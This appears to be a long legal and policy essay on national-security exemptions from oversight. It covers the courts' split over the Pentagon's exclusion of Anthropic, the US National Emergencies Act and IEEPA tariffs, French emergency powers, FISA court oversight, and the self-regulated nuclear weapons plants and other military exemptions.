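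The statute's wording partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not all require malice. But if "manipulate" covers any skilful control of a product, the words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" add almost nothing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it was worried about. The practical consequences also support Henderson's position. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons, so under the majority's definition they all "manipulate" their products. A supplier's main protection is then that the secretary must find its exclusion necessary.

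### The best case for the Pentagon

The government does not need to show that Anthropic would ever betray it, because Claude's refusals may be hard to predict. Anthropic trains Claude to follow broad principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom, and to balance helpfulness against harm. A developer that wrote a list of forbidden commands could show it to a customer, but a model that weighs principles may refuse a lawful order in a situation no tester thought of, and a commander might discover this in the middle of an operation. Each new version of the model could also weigh the principles differently. Thayer, who filed the only outside brief on the department's side, called this "operational uncertainty".

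Anthropic's offer to make exceptions may have made matters worse. Michael testified that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer would reasonably object to calling a supplier for permission during a fight. The department also wanted Claude out of its contractors' products, and just letting its own contracts lapse would not have achieved that. Congress also wrote "adversary" in 2010 but "any person" in 2018, and judges should assume that it meant the change.

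These are strong reasons for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin said it could do, but weaker reasons to treat Anthropic as a special danger. If the problem is that trained models are unpredictable, it also affects Anthropic's competitors, and accepting the "all lawful uses" term does not by itself change a model. The term still offers some protection, because a supplier that accepted it would presumably train its model to comply, and the department could sue if the supplier did not. But Lin noted that the government also feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. In that case, signing would not have removed the danger that supposedly made the exclusion necessary.

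Lin was also unconvinced by the argument about contractors. Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it, and ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers that the government has formally barred.

### Different statutes, different scrutiny

Much of the disagreement between the courts comes from Congress.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Lin) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
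| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Finding the secretary must make | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures "are not reasonably available" | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | None required by the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Required beforehand, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |

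The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition, so a judge could agree with both courts about what the statutes mean. Lin also reviewed the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went far beyond any risk to military systems and came with openly hostile language, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's supply chain. By the time it ruled, the D.C. Circuit could also consider Anthropic's failed request for reconsideration.

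These differences do not fully explain three of the courts' disagreements. The clearest is about less intrusive measures, because both statutes word the required finding identically. Lin wanted evidence that Hegseth had considered alternatives, and found only the statutory phrase repeated. Section 3252 gave her some extra support, because it required him to explain the alternatives to Congress. The D.C. Circuit accepted that he could prefer "a clean break" to the delay, cost and uncertainty of examining every contractor's use of Claude. This is a sensible reason for choosing exclusion, but the requirement means little if a secretary can satisfy it by pointing out that alternatives take longer to work out.

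The courts also disagreed about urgency. In early March the department gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude, while Michael was still trying to agree a contract. Lin saw no emergency in this. The D.C. Circuit accepted the need to move quickly, and thought Hegseth's refusal to reconsider in June showed that an earlier hearing would not have helped. That inference is doubtful, because Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was final. His later refusal may show only that officials are harder to persuade once they have committed themselves in public.

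The courts disagreed about motive partly because they counted different things as speech. Lin counted Anthropic's public criticism of the department during the negotiations. The D.C. Circuit's summary of its holding refers instead to the company's support for AI regulation, which Anthropic had expressed for years without losing its contracts. The D.C. Circuit's conclusion is much easier to defend on that definition, but harder to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, in which he cited the company's behaviour in the press as a reason for the higher risk.

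CCIA reports that the majority called for "more deference" when a case depends on assessments of national security. Lin also said she owed the government deference, but she compared its reasons with its own documents and conduct, as the law lords did with British detention policy in 2004. This did not require secret intelligence, and she issued her first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her ruling is evidence against Posner and Vermeule's claim that courts necessarily act too late and with too little information. The April order fits their account much better, since the judges cited an ongoing conflict as a reason not to interfere.

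The rulings show how a government can benefit from having two overlapping powers, since it can lose under the narrower one and still keep its exclusion under the broader one. Two rulings are too few to show which approach is more common. The condition on less intrusive measures, like "reasonable cause" in *Liversidge*, looks demanding, but its effect may depend on which judges hear the case. Legislators could strengthen a similar condition in an AI exemption by requiring the official to list the alternatives and explain why each would fail.

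### Where the exclusion stands

Lin's ruling and the D.C. Circuit's are both in force. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and contractors may do business with Anthropic outside their defence work. The § 4713 exclusion still bars the company's products from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. It also objected to the lack of notice and the conflict with Lin's decision. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back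 Anthropic*. The issue has become more important to other developers since June, when NSPM-11 required agencies to ensure that no supplier could restrict AI the armed forces depend on.

The full court had apparently not answered by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. News coverage up to late November contains no report of an appeal against her August ruling.

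The department's deadline for removing Claude passed at the start of September. If Anthropic wins on rehearing, it will regain the right to compete for defence contracts, but the department can still award them to other companies.

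## Whether legislatures and time limits hold

Even when judges accept the government's account of a danger, a legislature can vote to end an emergency power or set a date for it to expire. American and French legislators have tried both. The results depended largely on whether the power continued or expired if nobody voted, and on how much legislators knew when they voted.

### The National Emergencies Act

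In the early 1970s Senator Charles Mathias discovered that the national emergency President Truman declared in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, was still in force and that the government was using it to fight in Vietnam. A Senate committee found three more. *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?* (Little 2025) lists them as Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 and two that Richard Nixon had declared. Together the four gave the president access to hundreds of powers, including the power to seize property and impose martial law.

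Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Goitein (2022) explains how it was meant to work in *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers*, her testimony to a House subcommittee. Declaring an emergency gives the president access to powers in other statutes, and there are now more than 120 such powers. The president must publish the declaration, name the powers he intends to use and report the spending every six months. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress could end it sooner by a concurrent resolution, which needed a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature. Both chambers had to meet every six months to consider such a vote.

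The act does not define an emergency. An early draft did, but a Senate committee removed the definition because it feared the wording was broad enough to give presidents new authority. The committee left the definition to the individual statutes, most of which do not include one.

### What INS v. Chadha removed

In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* on a House of Representatives vote to deport an immigrant whom officials had allowed to stay. The Court held that Congress can override the executive in this way only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president. Concurrent resolutions don't go to the president, so Congress later replaced them in the National Emergencies Act with joint resolutions, which the president can veto.

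Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 of 100 senators. Under Ackerman's scheme, 21 opponents could eventually end it. The Court's ruling had a sound textual basis, since the Constitution requires Congress to present legislation to the president. But it left presidents with the powers and removed the check Congress had counted on when it wrote the act. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that Congress would now have to either withhold powers it could not define in detail or hand them over.

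*Chadha* does not excuse all the lapses that followed. Congress should have met more than 90 times to review existing emergencies, according to later testimony from the Brennan Center, but before 2019 its members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency. The executive also apparently stopped sending the required spending reports more than twenty years ago, except for emergencies that rest solely on the main economic-sanctions law. Posner and Vermeule predicted this kind of neglect when they argued that later Congresses do not enforce the restraints an angry Congress enacts.

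In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress succeeded in 2023, when it voted to end the COVID-19 emergency, but President Biden had already promised to end that one within months.

Presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the act by June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. About 50 were in force in mid-2025, as Reason's *The Government Shutdown Isn't Stopping Trump From Amassing 'Emergency' Powers* (2025) reported, and Trump has declared at least three more in 2026. The newest, declared on 26 August, concerns foreign equipment in the electrical grid (Willrich (2026), *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*). The oldest still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter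 froze Iranian government property after militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which presidents have now renewed 25 years in a row (Zhang (2026), *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

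These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Of the 79 emergencies in the Brennan Center's testimony, presidents had declared 72 solely or mainly to impose economic sanctions on foreigners. Sanctions often need to last for years, and Congress has repeatedly told presidents to impose them this way. In 2015, President Obama declared that Venezuela posed an extraordinary threat, but this was just the wording the White House used to formalise sanctions. When the Venezuelan government protested, one of his advisers explained that the United States "does not believe that Venezuela poses some threat to our national security".

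That explanation is honest, but it means that a president can declare an extraordinary threat without believing in one. The habit also affects the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. In August 2001, as the ordinary export statute was about to expire, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep its rules in force. Presidents were still renewing that emergency in August 2025, seven years after Congress passed a new statute. The old statute's end date moved the controls onto an emergency power that Congress found harder to supervise, instead of ending them.

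### The tariff ruling

Most of the sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Congress wrote it to narrow an older wartime law that presidents had been using in peacetime. IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad, and it lets the president regulate or prohibit many transactions with foreigners. By September 2025, presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA and 46 of them were still in effect, according to an update of Casey, Rennack and Elsea's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024).

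In 2025 President Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on imports from almost every country. That April the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency that covered Canada. The House did not vote on ending it in 2025 because its majority repeatedly changed the chamber's rules to avoid the vote the 1976 act required, a practice the National Taxpayers Union criticizes in *Congress Should End the US-Canada Trade Emergency*. One of these rules said the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days toward the act's deadline for a vote.

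The House finally voted on 11 February 2026, by 219 to 211, to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada (Fortune, 2026). *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) predicted a veto if the Senate agreed. Under the original act, simple majorities in both chambers would have been enough to end the emergency.

Nine days later the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). Chief Justice John Roberts held that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, and that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include it. The government had already collected more than $130 billion from the tariffs, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

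As in *Youngstown*, the justices asked what Congress had authorised, so they did not need to decide whether a trade deficit is an emergency. Within hours the administration imposed replacement tariffs under a 1974 trade law, which limits such duties to 150 days unless Congress extends them. In March Trump renewed the trade emergency for another year, even though he could no longer use it for tariffs.

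*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) points to a gap the ruling leaves open. Courts often treat the decision to declare an emergency as a political question they cannot review, and nearly 100 statutory provisions require only a declaration. On his first day back in office, Trump declared an energy emergency, which he later used to waive limits on his power to direct investment in domestic industry. A judge could hardly find that he had exceeded the waiver's terms, because its only condition was the declaration. Meanwhile, the administration was blocking wind farms, which is hard to reconcile with an energy shortage.

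Diamond also counts executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency", excluding those based on IEEPA. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many as any earlier president had in four or eight years. The count is crude because it can include orders that mention an emergency without using emergency powers, and can miss agencies' use of those powers without an order. But the increase is large, and Trump faced no crisis comparable to the pandemic that explained the previous peak. The Brennan Center had found that presidents mostly showed restraint in using emergency powers outside sanctions. If so, that restraint came more from habit than from the 1976 act, and a president could abandon it.

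Goitein wants every emergency to end after 30 days unless Congress approves it, with another vote for each renewal. House and Senate committees approved such a bill, the ARTICLE ONE Act, in December 2024 with only one vote against, according to Schmidt's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, but it went no further. Representative Chip Roy produced a new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), in June. The reform would get around *Chadha* because an emergency would end if Congress did nothing, so Congress would no longer have to overcome a veto to end it.

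### France in 1961

Article 16 of the French constitution of 1958 lets the president take whatever measures circumstances require when a grave and immediate threat interrupts the normal working of the state. He must first consult the prime minister, the heads of both chambers and the Constitutional Council. Parliament meets automatically, and he cannot dissolve the National Assembly.

Charles de Gaulle is the only president who has used Article 16 of the French constitution. He invoked it on 23 April 1961, after four generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September. He used them to let police hold suspects for up to fifteen days and to create a special military tribunal. When deputies tried to bring down the government in September, the president of the Assembly ruled their motion inadmissible. The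 following year the Conseil d'État held that it could not review the decision to invoke the article.

De Gaulle had good reason to take emergency powers in April, because rebel officers controlled a major city and the government feared that paratroopers would land near Paris. He had much less reason to keep them through the summer. The constitution required him to consult others before invoking the powers, but it didn't let anyone else end them.

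A 2008 amendment partly filled this gap. After 30 days, the head of either chamber, 60 deputies or 60 senators can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions still hold, and after 60 days the Council must examine the question even if no one asks. It publishes its opinion, but the opinion does not end the powers. No president has invoked Article 16 since, so the amendment remains untested.

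### The state of emergency of 2015 to 2017

France's more recent emergency rested on an ordinary statute of 1955, which gives parliament much more control. The government can declare a state of emergency for only twelve days, and any extension requires a new statute. President François Hollande declared one on the night of 13 November 2015, as gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. The police could then search homes without a judge's warrant, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes.

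The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. Parliament then extended the emergency five more times, until 1 November 2017. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches. Within weeks of the first vote, the minister used emergency powers to confine climate activists during a United Nations conference in Paris, and the Conseil d'État allowed it. The minister argued that policing their protests would divert officers from the terrorist threat, reasoning that could justify emergency measures against almost anyone whose activities require policing.

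Parliament was unusually well informed. The Assembly's law committee monitored the searches and house arrests from the start, and by January 2016 its chairman was reporting that most of the measures were becoming less useful. The deputies kept renewing the emergency anyway. In July 2016, just as the government was planning to let the emergency expire, a truck attack in Nice killed 86 people. After that, few legislators wanted to be responsible for ending it.

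The repeated votes had some effect, because each new statute gave parliament a chance to change the powers. In February 2016 the Constitutional Council struck down a rule that let police copy data from computers they found in a search. Parliament restored the power in July but required a judge's permission before the police could use the data. It also limited how long the minister could confine one person.

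In October 2017, before the emergency ended, parliament wrote versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary law. Prefects, who represent the national government locally, could close places of worship to prevent terrorism, the minister could restrict a suspect to one municipality, and police could search homes with a judge's approval. Parliament set these provisions to expire at the end of 2020, extended them to July 2021, and then made them permanent in a 2021 law. That law also made permanent a trial power that let the intelligence services run algorithms over communications data to detect terrorist threats.

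Critics see this as proof that emergency powers do not go away, and they are largely right about the powers to restrict suspects and close places of worship. But searches now need a judge's approval, which they did not in 2015, and parliament debated the new rules openly. A permanent power that requires a warrant may be better than an emergency power that does not. The sunset clauses were less useful, since parliament replaced both with permanent powers.

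### The Church Committee and the surveillance court

The French deputies knew which powers they were renewing, but most American legislators knew little about what their intelligence agencies were doing until a Senate committee under Frank Church began to investigate in 1975. The committee found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters in the United States between 1953 and 1973. The National Security Agency had obtained copies of millions of private telegrams under a secret arrangement with three companies. The FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation, and at one time it kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

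These programmes had run under presidents of both parties. A former senior FBI official told the committee that in ten years on an intelligence board he had never heard anyone ask whether a course of action was lawful. The committee learned this because it could subpoena documents and question officials under oath, while the agencies' usual overseers in Congress had mostly preferred not to ask about the programmes.

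In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve wiretaps of suspected spies and, later, terrorists. Its judges meet in secret and usually hear only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 the court approved more than 33,900 applications and rejected 11, or about one in 3,000.

This approval rate is weaker evidence of deference than it seems, because government lawyers can withdraw or rewrite an application when a judge objects. The court's presiding judge reported that over three months in 2013, about 24 per cent of applications changed substantially after the court questioned them. On a broader count that includes such changes, the court in 2017 granted 1,147 of 1,614 applications as submitted, modified 391, and denied 50 in part and 26 entirely. The judges therefore do scrutinise applications, but only on the facts the government supplies.

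In June 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden disclosed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over daily records of all its customers' calls. The court had approved this kind of collection since 2006 under a section of the Patriot Act about records "relevant" to an investigation. It did not write a full opinion explaining why the law allowed this until August 2013, after the disclosure. Other documents showed that in 2009 the court had learned that the NSA was routinely checking incoming records against 17,835 telephone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the legal standard. The judges had not known this earlier because they relied on the agency to report its own compliance.

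Congressional oversight had similar problems. Before Congress renewed Section 215 of the Patriot Act in 2011, the executive prepared a paper about the NSA's bulk data collection for members to read. The House intelligence committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House, so many representatives voted to renew a programme they had never heard of. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence in public whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. The director said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was untrue but could not say so without revealing classified information.

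The next renewal went differently. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members had clearance to read the files, reported in January 2014 that it could not find a case in which the telephone programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the statute did not authorise the programme. The section expired on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed a law that banned bulk collection and let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government. The section had always had an expiry date, but legislators used it to force a change only after they learned what they were voting on from a man whom the government charged with espionage.

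In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions that the court had missed in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. He then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and he found apparent errors in the other 25. The department later judged nearly all of the errors in the sample immaterial, so they do not show that the wiretaps were unjustified. But the judges had approved applications for forty years without seeing the supporting files, and an inspector who had access to them found the errors within months.

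### Emergencies across many countries

Researchers have also looked for patterns in samples larger than France and the United States, which are both rich, old democracies. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. By erosion they meant a decline in democratic attributes, which need not end in dictatorship. The increase is relative, so if a democracy's risk in a normal year were 5 per cent, its risk in an emergency would be about 8 per cent.

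This does not prove that emergencies cause the decline. Governments declare emergencies during insurgencies, riots and economic collapse, which can damage a democracy on their own. A leader who plans to weaken the courts may also declare an emergency as a first step. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge the problem by comparing an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse. In a revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), they describe emergencies as "ideal tools to erode democratic institutions", which puts more emphasis on how leaders use them.

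About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. In a 2022 article in *Public Choice*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared these provisions by how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it gains, then looked at what happened after natural disasters. The more power a constitution gave the executive, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. Basic rights suffered more afterwards where governments could declare an emergency more easily.

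This design solves part of the selection problem, because a country's constitution doesn't affect whether an earthquake strikes it. But countries that give their executives broad emergency powers may also have worse hospitals or weaker building codes. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result on deaths, and suggest that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. That could explain the loss of rights, but less obviously the deaths. The finding is at least evidence against the assumption that governments with more emergency power protect their people better.

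*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a University of Chicago Law Review essay, considers three ways terrorism can lead to democratic decline, and tentatively gives more weight to the growth of a repressive state apparatus and to populist politics than to emergency powers. If that is right, the permanent powers France kept after 2017 deserve as much attention as the emergency itself, and so do permanent exemptions for security agencies.

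### What the AI exemptions contain

Time limits did little when the official who held the power could renew it alone. The yearly renewals of American states of emergency are the clearest example, and the waivers in the 2024 US framework had the same weakness. Time limits worked better when the legislature had to vote on renewal, which led to amendments in France and ended the bulk collection of telephone records in the United States. Even so, a majority afraid of being blamed for the next attack will usually vote to renew.

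The national-security exclusions in the EU and South Korean AI laws, and the exemptions in the American state laws, need no renewal vote and last until somebody changes the law. To narrow the EU exclusion, the Commission would have to propose an amendment, and the Parliament and a qualified majority of the member states would have to agree to it. The governments that use the exclusion could block this, much as a president can veto a resolution to end an emergency he declared. If the exclusion expired after five years, those governments would need the Parliament's consent to keep it.

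An expiry date creates a problem for military AI that it did not create for telephone records. If the exemption lapsed, armies would suddenly have to apply civilian rules to systems already in use, so legislators would probably renew it at the last minute without much scrutiny. They could avoid this by letting the exemption expire only for new systems and giving agencies a few years to test the old ones.

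Disclosure is a little more common. South Korea publishes the decree that lists the exempt uses, and American developers must describe what they redact. But NSPM-11 dropped the 2024 framework's yearly public count of waivers, which legislators need in order to notice that an exception has become routine.

Only the Illinois law gives an outsider full access to information withheld under an exemption, and that outsider is an auditor whom the company pays. American security agencies have inspectors general, whose powers do not depend on any AI rule. They could examine an untested system as they examined the wiretap applications, although President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in January 2025. In Europe, national oversight bodies would have to do this work, and their powers vary widely. Nobody has to notify them of an excluded system, so they would first have to find out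 that it exists.

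## What happened when earlier safety laws exempted security agencies

For most of the Cold War, outside inspectors had no right to enter the American plants that made nuclear weapons. Most of the history of reason of state concerns laws that protect liberty, such as habeas corpus and limits on surveillance. The weapons plants are a closer precedent for AI safety rules, which mainly aim to prevent accidents and misuse. Congress has also exempted security agencies from laws on hazardous waste, air pollution and wildlife, and in some of these cases scientists were later able to measure the damage.

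### Weapons plants that regulated themselves

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission owned the weapons plants, set their safety rules and kept most of the results secret. When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it required them to get licences but did not extend licensing to the weapons plants. In 1974 Congress split up the commission, partly because the same officials were promoting and regulating nuclear power. It gave civilian reactors a separate regulator and moved the weapons plants to what became the Department of Energy, which continued to supervise itself. Private contractors ran the plants, and the government agreed to cover their liabilities.

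Rocky Flats, a plant about sixteen miles from Denver, began making plutonium cores for nuclear weapons in 1952. Plutonium scraps can ignite in air. In September 1957, a fire in one of the sealed cabinets where workers handled the metal spread to the building's filters, and plutonium escaped through the smokestack. Officials told the neighbours almost nothing. A second fire, in May 1969, caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. Independent scientists then tested the soil outside the fence and found plutonium. The plant's managers explained that most of it had leaked from drums of contaminated oil kept in an open field for years, not come from the recent fire.

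The Hanford plant in Washington state released radioactive iodine, which settled on pastures and reached children through milk. Most of it escaped in the 1940s, and one release was deliberate. In December 1949 operators processed uranium fuel before it had cooled properly, to help the air force learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production. This released about 8,000 curies of iodine, several hundred times as much as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Residents learned of the releases in 1986, when the Department of Energy published 19,000 pages of old records. A later study of 3,440 people who had been young children near Hanford found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, but the doses were uncertain, so the study cannot rule out harm to individuals.

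### How the plants came under outside law

In 1983 the Energy Department disclosed that its Y-12 plant in Tennessee had lost or could not account for about two million pounds of mercury. An environmental group, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, sued under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the hazardous-waste law of 1976. That law does not apply where it is inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, and the department argued that this exempted the whole plant from the law.

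In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984), a federal judge in Tennessee rejected the Energy Department's claim that its Y-12 weapons plant was exempt from the federal hazardous-waste law. The law already excluded nuclear materials covered by the Atomic Energy Act, and he saw no inconsistency in applying it to the plant's ordinary chemical waste. It also let the president exempt a federal site in the "paramount interest of the United States", so the department could lawfully ask for an exemption. As in *Youngstown*, the judge could decide the case by reading the statutes, without judging how many warheads the country needed. The department later accepted that the law covered its other plants too.

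On 6 June 1989, more than seventy agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided the Rocky Flats plant with a search warrant. Rockwell, the contractor then running the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Members of the grand jury also wanted to charge individuals, including Department of Energy employees, but prosecutors refused. The plant never resumed making plutonium cores, and its clean-up, which ended in 2005, cost about $7 billion.

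States still could not punish the Department of Energy effectively. In April 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine it for past violations at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly waived the federal government's immunity. Congress waived that immunity in October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which lets states fine federal sites under the hazardous-waste law. The act also required the department to draw up treatment plans for waste that is both radioactive and chemically hazardous.

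In its recent accounts, the department estimates that its remaining clean-up will cost more than $500 billion, mostly because of weapons production, with Hanford the largest share. Self-regulation did not cause all of that, since making plutonium leaves dangerous waste under any regulator, and many private factories also dumped chemicals before Congress passed the 1976 law. But an outside inspector would probably have noticed a field of leaking drums within a decade.

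### A safety board without members

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. In *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a slide presentation for the Energy Department, Sosson (2026) attributes this to growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. The board advises the energy secretary, whom Sosson calls both "operator and regulator" of the plants. Congress therefore added an outside adviser but kept the secretary as regulator.

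The five-seat board can investigate, station inspectors at the plants and publish recommendations that the secretary must answer, but it cannot enforce them. The department had never formally rejected a recommendation, according to AllGov's undated reference page *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. Formal acceptance does not prove that the plants made the repairs, though having to refuse safety advice in public gives the secretary some reason to accept it.

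The Department of Energy and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board have repeatedly disputed the board's access to nuclear plants. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed which sites and documents the board could see. Congress responded in the defence act for 2020 by requiring "prompt and unfettered access", and the two agencies signed an agreement in 2022. But the 2020 act also stopped most board members from staying on after their terms ended, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The board began to lose members once presidents stopped filling vacancies.

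The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had two members for most of 2025 and has had one since October of that year, when the acting chairman's term ended (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). It needs a quorum of three to take formal action. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, cited GAO's warning that after a year without a quorum the board could offer "only nonbinding advice". According to the trade publication Exchange Monitor, the departing chairman let senior staff keep demanding reports from the Department of Energy, and the technical staff kept working.

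The department has meanwhile restricted the board's access again. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), reported from Nevada, describes a letter to Congress in the summer of 2026 in which the board's chair said the department had withheld unredacted reports, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous activities. Without the schedules, inspectors can hardly observe those activities. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026), a campaign article, describes similar restrictions at the Los Alamos laboratory, which is expanding production of plutonium cores. It blames administrations of both parties for the board's empty seats.

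In August the department also remade Hanford's citizens' advisory board on its own authority, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026). The Department of Energy's *DOE Strengthens Hanford Advisory Board, Empowers Local Community* (2026) presents the change as a way to involve the people who live closest to the site and to match practice at other sites. Congress has not repealed the safety board or its right of access, but an executive that dislikes a watchdog can decline to appoint its members.

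### Groom Lake

The air force tests secret aircraft at Groom Lake, Nevada, the base known as Area 51. In 1994 former workers and the widows of two others sued, alleging that crews had burned toxic waste in open trenches there during the 1980s. They wanted the government to enforce the hazardous-waste law and to reveal what the workers had breathed. The EPA then inspected the base, and the law normally makes inspection results public.

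On 29 September 1995 President Clinton used the "paramount interest" clause to exempt the base from any waste law that might require the air force to disclose classified information about it to unauthorised people. The air force still had to dispose of its waste legally, and EPA inspectors could still enter. The statute limits each exemption to one year and requires the president to report it to Congress with reasons. Presidents of both parties renewed this exemption year after year.

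The workers lost because of a second protection, the state secrets privilege, which the air force secretary claimed as in *Reynolds*. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), a federal appeals court held that any trial would force the government to confirm or deny what was at the base. It dismissed the case against the air force entirely, without anyone having to prove that the burning was legal or harmless.

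Clinton's waiver was a very narrow security exemption because it set aside only disclosure. Combined with the state secrets privilege, it had a much broader effect, because only the federal government was left to enforce the law against its own air force. A legislature that exempts an agency from publishing its AI test results should therefore also decide how an injured person can use those results in court.

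### Sonar and the emergency of a court order

In 2007 and 2008 the navy trained off southern California with a powerful sonar that can injure whales. In its assessment, the navy predicted about 170,000 disturbances of marine mammals, including more than 500 possible injuries, though it said forty years of such training there had caused no documented injuries. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because the navy had not completed a full environmental impact statement before starting.

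A judge let the exercises continue under six conditions, including that the navy switch off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and reduce its power in certain water conditions. In January 2008 President Bush exempted the exercises from a coastal-protection law. The same day, a White House council approved a substitute for the impact statement on the grounds that the judge's order had created an emergency. The navy had scheduled the exercises a year earlier, so it had time to write the statement before they began.

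In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court removed the two conditions the navy still opposed. Chief Justice Roberts held that a court may issue an injunction only if irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. He gave "great deference" to senior officers who said the restrictions would spoil realistic training against quiet submarines. The Court did not decide whether the White House council had the authority to declare an emergency. The navy kept to the other four conditions and finished its environmental study soon afterwards. In 2015 it settled a later lawsuit by agreeing to limit sonar in important whale habitats off California and Hawaii.

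The officers' testimony deserved weight because they knew far more than the judges about hunting submarines, but they had no comparable expertise in whale injuries. A court reviewing an untested military AI system could likewise defer to commanders on how urgently they need the system and ask someone else how often it fails.

### The clean-air exemptions of 2025

The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from limits on toxic pollutants for up to two years at a time. The president must find that the technology to meet the limits is not available and that the exemption is in the national security interests of the country. No president had used the clause before 2025. In March of that year, the EPA gave companies an email address for requesting exemptions.

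Most of the companies that qualified were not military suppliers in the ordinary sense. President Trump's first proclamation, in April 2025, exempted dozens of coal-fired power plants. In July he added chemical factories, iron-ore processors and firms that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. He added copper smelting and coke ovens in the autumn. He argued that the country depends on these industries' products. That is true of the medical equipment, but it would also be true of most large industries.

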